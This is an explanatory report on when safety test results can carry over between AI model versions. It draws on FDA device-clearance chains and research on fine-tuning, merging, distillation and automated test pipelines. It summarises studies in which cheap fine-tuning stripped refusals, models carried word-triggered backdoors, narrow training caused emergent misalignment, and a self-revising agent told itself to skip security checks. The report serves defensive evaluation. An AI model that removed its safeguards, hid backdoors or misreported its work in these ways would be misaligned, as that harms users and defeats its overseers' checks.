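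A chain can also fail because a decision to inherit test results was wrong. Suppose each decision is right 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that all thirty decisions in a chain are right is 0.98<sup>30</sup>, or about 55%. For a chain of the 134 versions that Cursor could release in four weeks, it is about 7%. The 98% is an illustration, as nobody has published a measured rate.

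When every version is compared with a fixed reference, a mistake about version seven affects only version seven, because version eight's claim doesn't depend on it. Mistakes are just as common, and the chance of making none over thirty versions is still 55%. But any given version has a 98% chance of having inherited correctly, whereas at the end of a chain that chance can be as low as 55%. The 98% figure would probably fall somewhat as versions moved further from the reference, since there would be more for a light test to miss.

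Mistakes are also unlikely to be independent, because tests that don't cover a hazard will miss it in every version. The chance of a long run of correct decisions is therefore higher than 55% if the tests are good, and a long run of wrong ones is more likely if they aren't. A fixed reference doesn't protect against a gap in the tests, and only a different kind of examination will find one.

A fixed reference also becomes outdated, and replacing it takes a full assessment. If assessments take 28 days and run back to back, the reference model's weights will always be between 28 and 56 days old. A product that changes every five hours would go through up to 269 versions in 56 days. To stay within three points of the reference throughout, it could drift by only about a hundredth of a point per version on average. A product that is improving quickly will exceed the limit on capability. That at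 least makes the drift visible, and the developer will then have to choose between slowing down, assessing more often, and arguing that the gains don't matter for the risk.

### Fifty years of inheritance in medical devices

American regulators have applied this kind of reasoning to medical devices since 1976. A manufacturer can sell many devices by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that they are "substantially equivalent" to a device already on the market, known as a predicate. This route is called 510(k), after a section of the law.

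The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023), a draft guidance document, sets out the test for comparing a new device with a predicate, the older device. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market through 510(k), so these comparisons can form a chain.

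| | 510(k) | Appendix 2 of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Same intended use | No materially different risk scenario |
| Older products accepted without the full process | On sale before May 28, 1976 | On the market before July 10, 2025 |
| Inheriting from a product that itself inherited | Allowed | Unclear |
| Who decides | The FDA, before the device goes on sale | The company, which explains its decision to the AI Office |
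| Faulty predecessor | Barred if the FDA removed it or a court condemned it, but usable after a voluntary recall | Loses its status, and the company has six months to respond |

Small differences add up across chains of medical devices too. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) uses a surgical robot as a case study to describe a cycle in which regulators repeatedly clear devices whose materials, power source or place of use in the body differ slightly from those of the predicate. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) points out that long chains of predicates also make it hard to work out how a given device's equivalence was established.

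Sometimes little evidence is available at the beginning of the chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* looked at the eleven meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two of them, including one with 183 descendants, predated the 1976 law and had no safety information on the FDA's website. Six more had no public summaries, although the law requires them. The summaries for the other three mentioned bench tests but gave no details or results, and none presented clinical data.

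### Devices descended from recalled devices

Two studies published in the medical journal *JAMA* in January 2023 examined what happens when a predicate turns out to be faulty. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Krumholz and colleagues, 2023) started from all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the FDA's most serious kind, for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death.

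Of these devices, 127 had identifiable predicates, and 56 of the 127 (44.1%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. The recalled devices also included 104 that had served as predicates for 265 newer ones. Of the 104, 50 (48.1%) had at least one descendant with a Class I recall. Devices that relied on a recalled predicate had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall compared with matched controls (95% confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

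The 44.1% is a share of devices that had already failed, not of all devices. *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023) used a broader sample of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. Of these, 11.4% had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall by the end of 2020. Everhart and colleagues used software to extract the predicates from public documents, then modelled the probability of a recall. Only 6.1% of the devices cited a predicate with an ongoing recall. Those that cited three or more such predicates, 0.8% of the total, had a recall probability 9.3 percentage points higher than devices that cited none.

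Both studies are observational. Some types of device are riskier than others, and a risky type will tend to have recalls among both its older and newer devices. So the sixfold figure doesn't prove that faults passed from one device to the next, but it suggests that a predecessor's recall is a good reason to look harder at its descendants, whatever the cause.

Everhart and colleagues also reported two smaller findings. Devices that cited more predicates had more recalls, which the university's announcement, Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023), linked to unexpected effects of combining different devices. Merging two AI models raises the same concern, because neither parent's assessment covers the combination. Devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. This mildly supports keeping an old, well-understood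 reference, though the FDA noted that the best choice may differ by product. An old implant has years of safety data, while a recent software device may have better security.

The Institute of Medicine concluded that the 510(k) process can't ensure safe and effective devices and recommended scrapping it, according to *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, an article in the *Food and Drug Law Journal* that defends the process.

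*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) contains evidence for both sides. Of the recalled devices in its sample of 28,556 devices, 97% were cleared through 510(k). But devices that went through the FDA's stricter approval route, which requires clinical trials, were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices. The stricter route handles the riskiest devices, so its higher recall rate doesn't show that trials are useless. The higher rate also doesn't support the idea that inheritance is reckless for products of low or moderate risk.

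AI developers will have even less evidence. Recalls of medical devices accumulate over years of use, whereas a model in service for five hours may be retired before anyone notices its fault. A lineage with no recorded incidents could be safe, or its versions may have been retired too quickly for anyone to trace an incident to them.

The FDA draft advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls or, if there is no alternative, to explain how the new device deals with the known problem. This would also be a good rule for AI, with a direct test of the derived model in place of the explanation. The advice isn't binding, and the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the document as "under construction".

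### What a lineage record must hold

Pai's complaint about device chains also applies to AI models. No one can check whether a version should have inherited a test result if they can't reconstruct why it did. A useful record needs at least the following:

| Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the weights (a short code computed from the file) and dates in service | Establishing which version the results describe |
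| Every parent, including any model whose outputs went into the training data | Finding where a fault could have come from |
| Training data, method and compute since the parent | Judging whether training touched a dangerous subject or rewarded bad behaviour |
| System prompt, tools, filters and types of user | Checking that conditions of use haven't changed |
| The reference model, the date of its full assessment, and the conditions under which its safety argument fails | Checking that the starting point still stands |
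| For each risk, whether the result is the version's own or inherited, and from which model | Knowing which results fall if one assessment fails |
| Both models' scores, with the test edition, settings and margin of error | Repeating or challenging the comparison |
| Who approved the inheritance, and why | Holding someone responsible |
| All models derived from this version, and where copies are running | Finding everything affected by a fault |

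The developer must be able to search the record for both a model's ancestors and its descendants. Engineers usually want to know where a version came from, but when a model proves faulty, they urgently need to find the models derived from it.

Companies that follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* will already have some of this. Model Reports describe how a model was developed, how it differs from the company's other models, and how its versions differ in their risks and safeguards. Companies must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. The Code's security measures for unreleased weights include a registry of every device and location that stores them. But most of this paperwork covers a model as a whole. At 134 versions a month, the training system would have to write each version's record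 automatically, and the release gate should block any version whose record is incomplete.

### Withdrawing inherited results

Suppose a company has fully assessed a reference model and released thirty versions since. Versions 1 to 11 inherited its results on both hacking and biology. Version 12 had extra training on security code, so the company fully reassessed its hacking skills, and later versions inherited that result. Then a tester discovers that a broken tool made the reference model fail hacking tasks it could have solved.

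The company can no longer trust the reference's hacking result, so it can't reuse that result for versions 1 to 11. The hacking result for version 12 and its descendants is still valid, unless the new assessment used the same broken tool. The biology results are still valid for all thirty versions, unless those tests also depended on the tool. Without a separate record for each risk, the company would have to discard every result or guess which ones were still valid.

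The company should respond differently if the fault is in the model rather than the test. Suppose the reference model had learned from tampered training data to drop its safeguards when its input contains a certain phrase. All thirty versions may have the same weakness, including those with new hacking results, because further training doesn't reliably remove it. The company should then presume that every descendant has the fault until a direct test indicates otherwise.

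A workable procedure would go like this:

1. Mark the faulty result as withdrawn, stating the risk it concerns and whether the fault is in the test or the model.
2. Block new versions from inheriting it.
3. Search the lineage record for every version that depends on it, directly or through others, including retired versions that customers may still be running or have fine-tuned.
4. Test the affected versions directly, beginning with those that have the most users or the most dangerous capabilities.
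5. Restrict or replace any version that fails, or that can't be tested soon enough. An earlier version is a safe replacement only if it doesn't share the fault.
6. Tell customers who have built on the affected versions, and update the Model Report.
7. Choose another reference model or carry out a new full assessment.

The Gray Sheet's *Predicate Device Removal May Trigger 510(k) Rescissions* reported on a similar proposal for medical devices, under which the FDA could rescind a device's clearance if the FDA or the manufacturer had removed its predicate from the market for safety or effectiveness reasons. For AI, automatically withdrawing every descendant would often be excessive, since testing one directly may take only hours. Automatically suspending the inherited result is more reasonable, because the company must then replace the missing evidence.

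The six-month deadline, like any time-based trigger, should apply to the whole lineage. If it starts when the reference fails and keeps running through every later version, the company can no longer avoid the work by replacing the version.

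## Testing fine-tuned and niche variants

A parent model's test results apply to a derived model only if further training has left the tested properties largely intact. Since 2023, researchers have found that safeguards often weaken even when the training data is harmless, while dangerous capabilities seem to change much less unless someone trains for them. Neither the training data nor a variant's description reliably predicts the damage, so someone usually has to test the variant itself.

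### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The best-known early evidence comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, with one pass through each. They gave the models 330 harmful requests, covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got the worst grade.

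| Model | Training data | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | 0% | 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%, a far larger increase than ordinary data caused. Mixing 250 examples of good refusals into Alpaca, an ordinary dataset, lowered the rate after training from 31.8% to 21.8%, but adding 1,000 did no better.

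Qi and colleagues also trained a model to misbehave only when a request contained certain words. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on the ordinary test and 63.3% with the words added. Passing a refusal test therefore can't rule out a deliberate backdoor in a model from an unknown developer.

Both of those models are long out of date, and the effect of fine-tuning on safety seems to depend on who runs the training. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) again used Alpaca and Dolly, but when they fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model carried out fewer unsafe requests. They suspect that OpenAI had built safeguards into the service, which people who fine-tune downloaded weights would not have.

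Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without much change in its capability scores. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, a 2026 study of models that process speech, found that training Kimi-Audio on harmless questions and answers raised the success rate of jailbreaks by 53 points on one benchmark, while the model's reasoning score fell by only five points.

### The same recipe can give different results

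In their main experiment, Fraser and colleagues measured how much trivial details of fine-tuning affect a safety score. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on equal-sized portions of Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which set chance details of training such as the order of the examples, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. In all, they tested 150 checkpoints on 440 unsafe requests and counted how many requests each one carried out.

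Fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful on both data sets, but the size of the increase was much less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly carried out 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of that difference came from chance, because the models ran at a setting that varies the wording of their answers. Repeated tests of the same weights also gave different scores, which generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

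A refusal score therefore applies only to the weights that were tested, not to other weights produced by the same recipe. A firm that retrains its model every week on similar data, with the same settings, can't assume that last week's score still holds. It also shouldn't read much into a small difference between two versions if it tested each only once.

Fraser and colleagues found that Llama stayed much safer when they fine-tuned it on its own answers to the training questions than when they used answers written by people. The loss of safety seems to come mostly from new content in the training data, and only a little from the fine-tuning process itself. A developer could reasonably test more heavily when its data looks very different from what the parent model would have written.

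### An audit of public fine-tunes

Laboratory fine-tunes may not resemble the ones people download. In an audit from November 2026, *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared eight public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B and four from Qwen3-1.7B with the standard instruction-trained model of each family. The audit used 15 public benchmarks (12,538 prompts), grouped into four scores. This table shows the differences in percentage points, and a minus sign means the variant did worse than the standard model.

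| Variant | Resisting harmful requests | Resisting cyber misuse | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama family, mean of eight | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen family, mean of four | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 | −16.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 | −0.6 |
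| Abliterated (Llama) | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |

The Qwen average for harmful requests is misleadingly reassuring because it combines a coding model that lost 13 points with a model that gained 18, apparently by refusing far more of everything. The two coding models also differ greatly, so it is hard to predict a model's result from the label "coding fine-tune". Even the Llama variant whose makers set out to remove its refusals lost only two points. Han and Takahashi concluded that the descriptions published with the models cannot replace testing. Measuring how far each model's internal refusal mechanism had moved also predicted the results poorly.

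Han and Takahashi began with about 2,700 derivatives of four parent models, favoured those with good documentation, and then picked a varied set of twelve by hand, including some deliberately unsafe ones. Because the sample wasn't random, its averages can't be generalised to all public fine-tunes. One of the eight Llama variants is the raw model from before instruction training, which never had much safety training. Without it, the average loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1 for harmful requests, and from 4.8 to 0.6 for cyber misuse.

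### Narrow training can change unrelated behaviour

Bad training data on one subject can make a model misbehave on others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

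Researchers disagree about why. Some think the training strengthens a villainous persona the model could already imitate. Others think the model picks up on intentions implied by the data, and still others blame the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that each explanation rests on different models and data, so nobody has been able to test them against each other. A developer therefore can't tell from a data set how far its effects will spread.

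Standard tests can also miss the effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions. But when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

The insecure code had a stronger effect, but it showed mainly when the prompts involved code. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, it gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. When they asked for the answers as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, with only 20% insecure code in training. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour removed the misalignment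 on the usual questions, but some remained when the prompts looked like code.

Evaluators should ask a niche model the general safety questions twice, once as written and once in the style of the niche's data. For example, a legal model should get some of them phrased as contract clauses.

Testers should also measure several behaviours separately. Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,202 items that covers eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and help with weapons. They compare a fine-tuned model with its parent and leave out items on the subject of the training, so that a model trained on bad medical advice doesn't count as broadly misaligned just for giving more of it. Across eight open models and 13 data sets, variants with almost the same overall rate of misalignment had very different profiles across the eight behaviours. However, they trained each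 combination of model and data set with a single random seed, and Fraser and colleagues' results suggest that chance could account for part of any one profile.

Their control models, trained on the same prompts as the misaligned ones but with good answers, showed almost no emergent misalignment. The risk seems to come mainly from bad examples in the data, so a firm that checks its data carefully faces less of it. But Dubiński and colleagues found some misalignment even when bad examples made up only 5% of the mix, and few firms check their data well enough to rule out such a small share.

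Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more sceptical of the whole phenomenon. They reproduced it but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the effect, but most of that reversal disappeared when they controlled for answer length. This is a reason to doubt any particular rate, and to doubt that a quick repair has worked.

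### Inheriting traits through data and merging

A model distilled from another model's outputs can also pick up some of that model's traits along with its skills. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that models that had learned to reason through distillation agreed with stereotypes on 10.5% of ordinary prompts, compared with 4.9% for standard instruction-trained models. Toxicity rose only slightly, and protection of private information improved.

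Fine-tuning can pass a trait from one model to another through data unrelated to that trait, an effect known as subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment, which Cloud and colleagues devised. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a student model on those numbers, and the student acquires the same preference. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), which demonstrates the effect on seven new tasks, subliminal learning works even after researchers filter every trace of the trait from the data, and it can transmit misalignment as well as harmless preferences.

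Subliminal learning works most reliably when teacher and student come from the same original model, but it can also occur between different models if the teacher's outputs cover a broad range of subjects. The experiments in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) produced the effect only with low-rank training, which adjusts a small set of added weights. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have found the effect brittle.

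These conditions are common in practice, though. When a company trains each version partly on text from an earlier one, the teacher and student usually share an ancestor, and low-rank training is popular for niche models because it costs little. Filtering the data is not enough in that case. The company should test the teacher as carefully as it would test a parent model, and test the student for traits as well as skills.

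Merging combines the weights of two or more models, with little or no training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended each of two instruction-trained models with the raw model it was trained from, in varying proportions. As the raw model's share grew, safety scores on a toxicity test fell towards the raw model's level, but knowledge of hazardous subjects hardly changed. Qwen-2.5-7B, for instance, scored between 60% and 62% on the hazardous-knowledge test throughout. The paper argues that such a blend is at least as safe as the raw model, which anyone can already download. That may justify publishing the blend, but it doesn't help a company that plans to use the blend in place of the safer instruction-trained model.

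Merging two separately fine-tuned models is less predictable. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends running adversarial attacks on the merged model itself, because combining the weights may create weaknesses that neither original model had.

Fine-tuned models also inherit weaknesses to particular attacks. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) notes that attack prompts optimised against a parent model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts optimised against unrelated models. Testers should keep every attack that has worked on a parent and replay it on each descendant, which takes little effort and doesn't require devising new attacks.

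A version can inherit faults through its instructions as well as its weights. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao et al., 2026) describes an experiment on an AI agent that could revise its own instructions. Tampered test tasks led it to add an instruction to skip a standard security check. Its successors kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on clean tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean data. Testing the weights alone would have missed this, so testers need to include the instructions and tools that a version will use.

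Models descended from the same parent may share a fault without having inherited it. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that each model may have learned the fault separately from the same data. To tell whether the fault was inherited, evaluators need a lineage record and a separate test of each model, including the parent.

### Proving that an update is safe

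If researchers could prove in advance that an update leaves some property intact, nobody would need to retest it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, have a method that does this for small networks:

1. Choose a property and a limit, such as an average error of at most 10% on an existing task.
2. Draw a box around the current weights by giving each weight a lowest and a highest permitted value.
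3. Calculate the worst result that any combination of weights in the box could produce on each test example. The method does this by passing the ranges through the network layer by layer.
4. Enlarge the box as far as possible while the worst average stays within the limit.
5. Train the new version in any way at all. If a weight ends up outside the box, move it back to the nearest edge.

Here *φ* is the error on one example, between 0 and 1, and *δ* is the limit. The guarantee is that the expected value of *φ* is at most *δ* for every set of weights in the box. A developer can measure *φ* on only a finite number of examples, *N*, so the worst average error across the box on those examples must be below the limit by at least √(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*)), where *β* is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong. With 1,000 examples and *β* at 5%, this margin is 3.9 points, so guaranteeing an error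 of at most 10% requires a worst measured average of 6.1% or lower. With 10,000 examples, the margin shrinks to 1.2 points.

The guarantee is strong in one respect, because it doesn't depend on the new training data or method. It also prevents drift across successive versions, since the hundredth update inside the box is subject to the same limit as the first.

The assumptions are harder to satisfy. The test examples must be independent draws from the same distribution as real use, and they must play no part in training. That is plausible for routine inputs but not for jailbreaks, which attackers design to be unlike the examples a developer has tested. The guarantee also covers only an average, so it can hold even if rare disasters occur, and it doesn't cover any property that *φ* doesn't measure. It applies only to people who agree to stay in the box, and someone who has downloaded the weights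 can ignore that limit.

The other obstacle is network size. The bounds get looser as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers of a deep network can end up practically frozen. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a network with two small convolutional layers that reads handwritten digits, and on an image classifier in which they updated only the last layer. For text, they trained classifiers on numerical summaries produced by language models. The method is far from covering a chatbot's refusals, but it might already suit the small classifiers that some companies use to screen a chatbot's inputs. Those classifiers also need frequent updates.

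### Testing a family's worst case

A developer can also test once for how dangerous any descendant of a model could become. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, a pair of models with downloadable weights. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took a nearly finished copy of the larger model and used OpenAI's own training methods to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They also trained it to stop refusing requests. They wanted to imitate an expert attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

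OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, another of its models, which it had placed below its "High" level of risk in both biology and hacking. In biology, the altered gpt-oss improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal tests, did worse on the others, and roughly matched it on a set of outside tests. In hacking, the extra training made little difference, and the model stayed behind o3. OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

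A result like this is very useful for evaluating niche models. If a well-funded attempt to make a model dangerous fell short of the danger level, a version that a clinic fine-tunes on appointment notes will almost certainly fall short too. The altered model refused almost nothing, so this conclusion holds even for descendants whose refusals are badly damaged.

But the bound is an estimate, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have set it too low. Their training sets were fairly small, their tools were basic, and they covered only the two risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously. A bound also becomes outdated as training methods and tools improve, so it needs an expiry date. It also assumes that new skills come from an attacker's own efforts, so a descendant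 merged with a stronger model, or trained on a stronger model's outputs, could exceed it.

Tendencies, unlike hacking skill, need testing in each descendant. Hacking skill lies roughly on a scale, so a test near the top gives some information about everything below it. Tendencies don't share such a scale, since a model can become more deceptive without becoming more prejudiced. Dubiński and colleagues' fish recipes even produced a fault that nobody would have thought to train for. The worst case is also uninformative, because someone who sets out to make an open model lie or flatter can probably do it. Knowing that a family could produce a deceptive model doesn't help a hospital decide whether a particular model is deceptive.

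Few niche developers can rely on a published bound. When *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* appeared in August 2026, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model known to have been tested this way before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) urges developers to consider all the variants that others might make, because ordinary tests of the released model give only a lower bound on the worst case.

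### Choosing tests for a medical model

Suppose a company fine-tunes an open eight-billion-parameter model on clinical questions and answers, and plans to use it to draft replies to patients. The original model's developer has published a full assessment and a worst-case test in biology and hacking. The company wants to know which tests to run on its own version.

Experience with medical models suggests that the evaluation of a fine-tuned variant should not rely on its parent's safety results. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) used Japanese medical conversations designed to draw out unethical answers to compare two medical models with their Qwen3 parents. The smaller model scored 4.50 for safety against its parent's 5.60, and the larger one 4.85 against 6.40. Medical fine-tuning doesn't always reduce safety, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*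 (2026) found that one medical model, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its parent, while three other medical families were less safe.

| Test | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, including attacks that worked on the parent | Repeat | Training often weakens refusals |
| Harmless requests that sound alarming | Repeat | The model may refuse patients who need help |
| Deception, sycophancy and other general behaviour | Repeat, in plain and medical wording | Faults may appear only in prompts that resemble the training data |
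| Dangerous biology and chemistry | Repeat a short benchmark | Medical data is close to the subject |
| Contradictory records, patients' backgrounds, high-risk questions | Add | The parent's assessment probably didn't cover them |
| Expert testing of hacking skills | Skip | The worst-case test covers them, and the data contains no code |

The use-specific tests should check for mistakes that medical models are known to make. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medically fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original model on every safety measure. It had trouble with contradictory information and showed more bias between demographic groups. The company could write cases in which the notes list an allergy and the patient denies having one, and could submit the same symptoms with only the patient's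 age, sex or ethnicity changed. Doctors should decide what counts as a good answer.

The tests should also measure how much harm an answer could do. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) points out that specialist training can make a model's unsafe answers more specific and easier to act on. If two models answer the same share of dangerous questions about overdoses, but only one gives accurate doses, that model can do more harm.

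These tests can all be run quickly. Suppose the company runs 440 harmful requests five times each, and a 3,202-item test of eight behaviours once in plain wording and once in medical wording. At 500 tokens per answer and 100,000 tokens a minute, the model would produce all 8,604 answers in about 43 minutes, not counting the grading or the use-specific cases.

If the version fails, the company can mix examples of good refusals into the training data or try a patch. Han and Takahashi extract a patch once from the standard model and add it to any of its fine-tunes without further training. On the Llama models, the patch recovered about 55% of the average loss across the four scores. On the Qwen models, it improved resistance to harmful requests, but it increased needless refusals or reduced general ability more sharply than on Llama. Either remedy creates a new version, which needs the same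 tests.

For a coding model, the company should repeat the hacking tests, because its training data is close to that subject, but could skip most of the biology tests. It should add tests for whether the model writes insecure code and whether it stays within its permissions when given access to real files. It is especially important to include general questions in the form of code, given what Dubiński and colleagues found. If the worst-case test of the model family included a serious attempt to improve its hacking ability, the company can treat that result as an upper limit, but should use a benchmark to check that its own model is well below it.

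### When the lineage is undocumented

All of this assumes that the company knows which model it started from. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face document no parent model, and nobody verifies what the rest claim about theirs.

Software can often identify a model's parent from its weights. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares small samples of a model's weights with those of possible parents. In a test on 15 public models with eight candidate parents, it named the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and raised no false alarms. For some merged models, it can also estimate how much each parent contributed. If the company can't see the weights, it can use the method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, which needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to given pieces of text.

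These methods trace where a model's weights came from, which is only part of its lineage. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduces a weight comparison that distinguishes a model's descendants from models that only learned from its outputs. A distilled student looks unrelated to its teacher in such a test, so finding no relation doesn't rule out traits passed on through generated data. Evaluators can identify the teacher only from the developer's records.

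A company that identifies the parent model can compare it directly with the variant, but still won't know what the variant's training data contained. It should therefore test every general behaviour and each major dangerous capability, without skipping any because it assumes the data was harmless. The variant could also have a backdoor that ordinary tests wouldn't trigger, which is a good reason to keep the model away from sensitive records and powerful tools.

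If the company cannot find the model's parent, it has no earlier results to reuse and has to assess the model as if it were new. Fine-tuning a documented model instead will nearly always be cheaper for a small firm.

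## Building an automated test pipeline

When a developer releases several versions a day, software has to do the routine testing and send only the doubtful cases to experts. Developers usually set up a pipeline that starts whenever training produces a version someone intends to use. The version goes into service only if it passes every stage.

### The six stages

Cheap stages come first, so that a broken version fails before anyone pays for a long test.

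1. **Register.** The training system writes the version's lineage record, and a version with a gap in its record goes no further.
2. **Quick checks.** A script sends the version a few hundred prompts and looks for garbled answers, broken tool calls, missing filters and a collapse in refusals.
3. **Light test suite.** The version answers a few thousand questions on dangerous capabilities, refusals, needless refusals and general behaviour, and software scores the answers. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends including a frozen set of important cases and past failures, and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or the underlying documents change.
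4. **Automated audit.** Another AI model holds long conversations with the version and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A judge model scores the transcripts.
5. **Release gate.** Software compares the scores with those of the reference model and the previous version. It then passes the version, blocks it or escalates it.
6. **Escalation.** A person reads the transcripts, reruns anything odd and decides.

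| Stage | Assumed time per version | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Seconds | Unknown parents, wrong prompt or tools | Anything about behaviour |
| Quick checks | 1 minute | Broken versions, large losses of refusals | Small changes |
| Light test suite | 15 minutes | Changes in anything the questions cover | Behaviour that takes many turns to appear |
| Automated audit | 1 hour | Deception, flattery and misuse of tools in long tasks | Rare faults, and faults the auditor doesn't look for |
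| Release gate | Seconds | Scores outside the tolerance | Whatever the tests missed |
| Escalation | 3 hours of an expert's time | False alarms, faulty tests | Faults that raised no alarm |

The gate needs its middle option because some evidence is too serious to ignore but too weak to block a release, such as a single transcript in which the new version lies about its work. Until someone decides whether to release that version, the previous one should stay in service, and any newer version trained from the doubtful one should also wait.

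### Scalable evaluations and deep dives

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm through biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. It similarly divides testing into scalable evaluations and deep dives, and OpenAI gave more frequent releases as one reason for this approach. Scalable evaluations are automated tests that measure a proxy for a dangerous capability. For each one, OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score at which a model may have the capability. Deep dives are slower and check the automated results against further evidence, including attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside evaluators.

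Every model the framework covers goes through the scalable evaluations before release. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, which can either decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the automated scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may stop there without having an expert examine the model.

The framework covers incremental updates and distilled models only if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A developer can't notice such an increase without measuring capability, so some automated tests have to run even on versions the framework doesn't cover. OpenAI runs these capability tests on a version that almost never refuses, which may mean training a separate variant. A company on a five-hour cycle would struggle to do that each time, but it could train the variant periodically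 and run ordinary capability tests in between.

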